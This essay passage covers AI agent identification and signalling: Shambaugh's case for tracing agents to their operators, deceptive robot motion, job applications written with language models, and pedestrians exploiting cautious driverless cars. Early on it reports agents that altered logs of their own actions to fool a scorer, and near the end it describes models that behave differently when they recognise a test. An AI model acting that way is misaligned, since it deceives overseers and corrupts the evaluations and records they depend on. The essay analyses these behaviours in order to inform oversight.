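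They based this on more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Many agents had impossible tasks. These agents had found a way to produce the required answer but believed the scorer would reject it because of how they had obtained it. A stolen answer would have had the same problem, but knowing how the scorer worked might have helped them fool it.

The transcripts also show why it can be hard to tell whom an agent is working for. OpenAI ran all the agents, but 9 of 30 chosen at random had received work that traced back to one coordinating agent. An identifier naming OpenAI would have been accurate but would not have revealed the coordinating agent's role.

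The transcripts were not completely reliable either. In about 7% of those the investigators checked, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. Agents that explained why they wanted to alter the record said they wanted to fool the scorer, not people. The changes would still mislead anyone reading the log, so an agent should not be able to change the log of its own actions. Outsiders also depend on the company that holds the logs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although the investigators stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also covers what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

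### Objections to identification

Shambaugh wants rules that would let people identify agents and trace them to their operators. One objection is that such rules would expose people who have done nothing wrong, such as someone who reasonably wants an agent to ask a clinic about a test anonymously. Even people who have caused harm may face a harsher reaction than they deserve. Shambaugh found clues to the location of the matplotlib agent's operator but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt.

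People can prove that they control an agent without making their names public. When Shambaugh was looking for the agent's operator, he asked them to send him a unique code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts, so they could remain anonymous. A platform could go further by recording operators' names and releasing them only after serious harm, though users would have to trust it to keep the list safe. The Commission's guidelines seem to leave less room for anonymity, since they require an agent to disclose whom it is acting for.

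Forgery is a more practical problem. A dishonest operator can leave out a trailer or copy someone else's user-agent name, and AISI's agent invented whole people. Humans also pose as agents, and Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University estimate that they produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Signatures would make it harder to impersonate a trusted company, and a maintainer could then take extra care with unsigned work. She would still have to read signed code, because knowing who sent it doesn't make it safe.

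Identification may also shut out useful agents. If every agent announced itself, a website could block them all, including one that fills in forms for a blind user. Large companies would probably get their keys recognised more easily than hobbyists. But maintainers have good reasons to turn agents away, since reviewing takes hours of unpaid work and easy tasks help train new contributors.

*The AI Attribution Paradox* offers some reassurance about disclosing AI use. Commits that openly credited AI received only slightly more scrutiny than others, and there was no sign of a backlash. But a study of commits may miss contributions that maintainers rejected immediately, so it could understate the penalty for disclosure.

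A ban can also make agents harder to recognise. In the invented example, 60% of agents' contributions carried the mark, and an unmarked contribution had a 15% chance of coming from an agent. If the maintainer rejects everything marked and operators respond by marking only 10%, that chance rises to 28%. She would learn more by accepting good work from agents that identify themselves and telling them quickly when she doesn't want a contribution.

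## Can an agent that is easy to read still mislead?

An agent that openly says what it is and whom it works for can still mislead people about what it is about to do. People infer an agent's goal by asking which goal would make its behaviour sensible. An agent with a model of this inference can predict what an observer will conclude from each possible action, and choose the action that leads to a particular conclusion. Legible robots already work this way. But the conclusion does not have to be true, so the same planner can make a false goal look as obvious as a true one.

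In the earlier example of a robot arm and two cups, a start that curved out to the side of one cup gave the observer an 82% belief that the arm was heading for it. If the arm's goal is the other cup, the same start leaves her with only an 18% belief in the true goal. The misleading path is also longer. The arm travels 12 in total if it turns back for the other cup, compared with 10.5 if it continues to the one it curved towards.

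### A robot that reaches for the wrong bottle

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, built a planner of this kind by turning the legibility score round, so that the robot minimises what a legible one would maximise:

Deceptive motion minimises the average of P(true goal | motion so far)

When there are two possible goals, the deceptive planner makes the robot exaggerate its movement towards the wrong one. The researchers also planned "switching" movements, which point to each goal in turn, and "ambiguous" ones, which keep both goals equally likely for as long as possible. When 313 people watched clips of a dot moving in these ways, exaggeration misled them most. In the ambiguous clips, the dot went straight up the middle, but a surprising number of viewers were very confident that it was heading for one side.

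Another study used a real robot arm and two bottles. The viewers it deceived had reasoned sensibly. Some said the arm's first movement "seemed like an inefficient motion if the robot were reaching for the other bottle". When the arm began to turn back, some thought it was only adjusting its angle. A few viewers guessed the right bottle from the beginning, but because they were mistaken about how the arm worked.

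Twelve people then played a game in which they had to guess which bottle the robot would take and grab it first. The robot moved honestly in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Seven players thought it had meant to deceive them, three thought the arm had to move that way, and two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand. On average, players trusted the robot less afterwards and rated it a better opponent. One player's trust didn't fall because the robot had broken no rules. Others agreed that it had broken no rules but said they now knew it could trick them. Twelve people are too few to show how common these reactions are, but a player who thinks the arm had to move that way has little reason to be more careful next time.

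Deception became less effective with repetition. In a six-round study with 51 people, exaggeration fooled everyone in the first round but far fewer by the last. If a robot always points to the wrong bottle, people can choose the other one. In theory, the robot's best strategy is therefore to lie half the time at random, which makes its movements worthless as evidence, so people should ignore them. But people mostly kept believing the movements over the six rounds, and this mixture misled them more than constant exaggeration or constant ambiguity did. The honest movements seem to have kept the lies believable.

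Later planners can hide an agent's goal for longer. In user studies reported in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), the 2015 method revealed the true goal after about a quarter of the path, while two newer methods misled people for up to half of it. Hiding a goal can also serve a good purpose. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), which considers several observers at once, mentions robots that avoid crowded areas during sensitive tasks to protect people's privacy.

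### When can an observer rely on a signal?

A signal is reliable when both parties want the same outcome. Hanabi partners share a score, so neither gains by giving a false hint. A car and a pedestrian share only some interests. Both benefit from avoiding a crash, so a car has little to gain by falsely signalling that it will stop. But it may gain by falsely signalling that it won't, since the pedestrian might then let it go first.

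When interests conflict, a signal can still be reliable if a false one costs the sender more than it gains. The economist Michael Spence analysed this case in 1973. Suppose that clients take a carefully tailored job application as a sign that the writer understands the job, and that sending one is therefore worth $20 on average. A freelancer who understands the job can write it in 15 minutes, while one who doesn't needs an hour to fake it. Both value their time at $30 an hour. A language model then cuts the work to one minute for either of them. (All the figures are invented.)

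| | Understands the job | Doesn't understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing by hand | $7.50 | $30 |
| Net gain | +$12.50 | −$10 |
| Cost with a language model | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Net gain | +$19.50 | +$19.50 |

When people write applications by hand, only those who understand the job find it worthwhile to tailor one, so a tailored application shows the client that the applicant understands the job. When people use a language model, everyone sends one. If one applicant in five understands the job, the chance that a tailored application comes from such a person drops from 100% to 20%, the same as the client's estimate before reading it.

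The signal stops working once a freelancer can fake an application in less than 40 minutes, because faking then costs less than $20. If a tool saved everyone only five minutes, the signal would still work, because faking would still cost too much.

### Job applications after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found a similar change on Freelancer.com, where clients post small jobs and freelancers bid for them. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score how well each application fitted the job, based partly on whether the writer had read the details. They measured effort by the time between a freelancer opening the job post and applying. This averaged only about a minute and a half before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so clients had been relying on small differences in effort.

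Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher on how well an application was tailored to the job improved a freelancer's chances as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Freelancers with higher scores tended to have put in more effort, and those who put in more effort were more likely to finish the job successfully. After ChatGPT's release, clients' willingness to pay for a tailored application fell sharply, and a high score no longer predicted that the freelancer would finish the job. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to take less effort.

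Galdin and Silbert also estimated that, without written signals, the most able fifth of freelancers would get 19% fewer jobs and the least able fifth 14% more. These figures come from a simulation of the pre-ChatGPT market in which applications carry no information, so they describe an extreme case rather than what has happened since.

Real job applications may still convey some information about applicants when language models help write them. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants. The better letters did not bring more interview invitations, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that mattered less to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good letters written by people more highly. But they have to recognise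 such letters, and Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) describe current tools for detecting AI writing as unreliable.

### Penalties and track records

Penalties can make a signal reliable again without making honest people work harder. The penalty has to satisfy one condition:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from a false signal

If a false application gains $20 and clients detect one in ten, the penalty must be more than $200 to make lying unprofitable on average. Honest applicants pay nothing unless someone accuses them wrongly. Collecting the money is difficult when a sender can abandon one account and open another, or invent several people, as the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise did. A platform could solve this by requiring a deposit, although some honest newcomers couldn't afford it.

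A track record can also replace effort as a sign of ability, but it was a poor sign on Freelancer.com. Freelancers' reputations and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the estimated variation in their ability. Newcomers have no track record, and their share of applications rose from an eighth to about a fifth after ChatGPT was released.

Records are more useful when they compare what an agent signalled with what it did. In the bottle game, someone who kept a tally over a few dozen rounds would notice that a robot lying at random was no more likely to take the bottle it pointed to than the other one. Pedestrians can't keep such a tally for a fleet of driverless cars, but a regulator with access to the cars' data could.

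### Cars that always give way

Being easy to read can also put a car at a disadvantage, because pedestrians who are sure it will stop can step out whenever they like. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) analyses crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which each side would like the other to give way but a collision is the worst outcome for both. He imagines Manhattan, San Francisco and downtown Phoenix in gridlock in 2050.

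Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 point by going first, gets 0 by waiting, and loses 1,000 if the car hits her. These payoffs and the probabilities in the table are invented.

| Approaching car | Chance that it fails to stop | Her average payoff if she steps out |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1 in 100 | −9.01 |
| Cautious driverless car | 1 in 100,000 | +0.99 |

In Millard-Ball's model, a pedestrian should wait for a human driver but step out in front of a driverless car. Her best choice switches at a risk of about 1 in 1,000. Millard-Ball explains in UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* that the pedestrian knows a driverless car won't be drunk or distracted and will follow the law. His model suggests that pedestrians could act "with impunity", which might make city centres better for walking but driverless cars slower and less attractive to buy.

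Whether this counts as exploitation depends on who has the right of way. A pedestrian who confidently uses a marked crossing may only be claiming a right that human drivers often ignore, while someone who steps out mid-block is taking advantage of the car's caution. Either way, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out, the pedestrian has to know that the car is driverless, and marker lamps would make that easier to tell.

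Evidence that people take advantage of cautious cars is still thin. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) cites a questionnaire, a video study and a model as signs that pedestrians may do so, but the model is Millard-Ball's own. In September 2026, Carscoops' *PSA* described a video of a man who hid behind a pole and jumped out in front of a Tesla Cybercab. He kept trying to provoke the car, which stopped every time, and a Jeep got stuck behind it. He seems to have been testing the car rather than trying to cross, and one video can't show how common such behaviour is.

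### How firm should a cautious car be?

Camara and Fox model the encounter as a game in which a car and a pedestrian approach the same spot, each choosing at every turn to move one square or two. Both receive a small penalty for delay and a large one for a collision. If the car always slows down, a steady stream of pedestrians can hold it up forever. If it follows the game's best strategy, it occasionally refuses to yield and, in a very small share of encounters, hits someone. This risk gives pedestrians a reason to let it pass.

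Camara and Fox reject this as a solution for real roads, calling it unethical and pointing out that a death caused by such a deliberate programming decision might legally count as murder. They suggest replacing the rare crash with milder, more frequent penalties, such as sounding the horn or driving close enough to make people uncomfortable. In the invented example, a penalty deters the pedestrian if its size multiplied by its frequency is more than about 1. A collision that loses her 1,000 points would have to happen about once in every 1,000 times she steps out, while a fright that loses her 2 points would have to happen about half the time.

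Even the milder penalties are hard to defend. Camara and Fox say the legal status of such penalties is unclear, and a car can't easily tell someone who is exploiting it from a child or a blind person who hasn't noticed it. The authorities could impose penalties instead. Camara and Fox mention reports that Shenzhen in China has tried using face recognition to fine people who cross illegally, which would deter some of them but also mean watching everyone else.

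A car could also bluff by rolling forward as if it won't stop, even though it always will. This deceptive motion would probably work less well once people learned the trick, as constant exaggeration did in the six-round study. A video of one person calling the bluff could show people across a city that every car with the same software will stop.

Making the car firm but honest seems more promising. It would go promptly when it has priority and the way is clear, and stop whenever somebody is already in front of it. This wouldn't deter a man who jumps out from behind a pole, but it would prevent many of the delays caused by hesitation, which is roughly the problem Waymo said it wanted to solve.

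### Good behaviour during a test

Camara and Fox also tried to measure how people weigh time against safety. When pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory, they behaved as if a collision were no worse than a delay of about three seconds. In virtual reality, people facing an approaching car accepted almost any delay to avoid a collision. Camara and Fox think the people in the laboratory felt safe and, because researchers were watching, treated the task as a competition.

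AI agents present a similar problem because some language models behave differently when they recognise a test. They aren't necessarily trying to deceive anyone, since a test may differ from ordinary work in ways that affect their behaviour. Either way, good conduct in a test they recognise is weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere, just as players couldn't predict the robot's behaviour in the third round from its two honest practice rounds.

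Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that an agent is always careful or that it is careful only when it recognises a test. If the second kind of agent recognises every test, both kinds always pass, so even a thousand passes leave the probability that the agent is always careful at 50%. If the second kind misses one test in 20 and fails every test it doesn't recognise, it has about an 8% chance of passing 50 tests in a row. Fifty passes would then raise the probability that the agent is always careful to about 93%.

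Evaluators therefore learn more from tests the agent can't easily tell apart from ordinary work than from adding more tests it recognises. They can also check records of what it did in ordinary use, provided it can't tell in advance which ones they will check.
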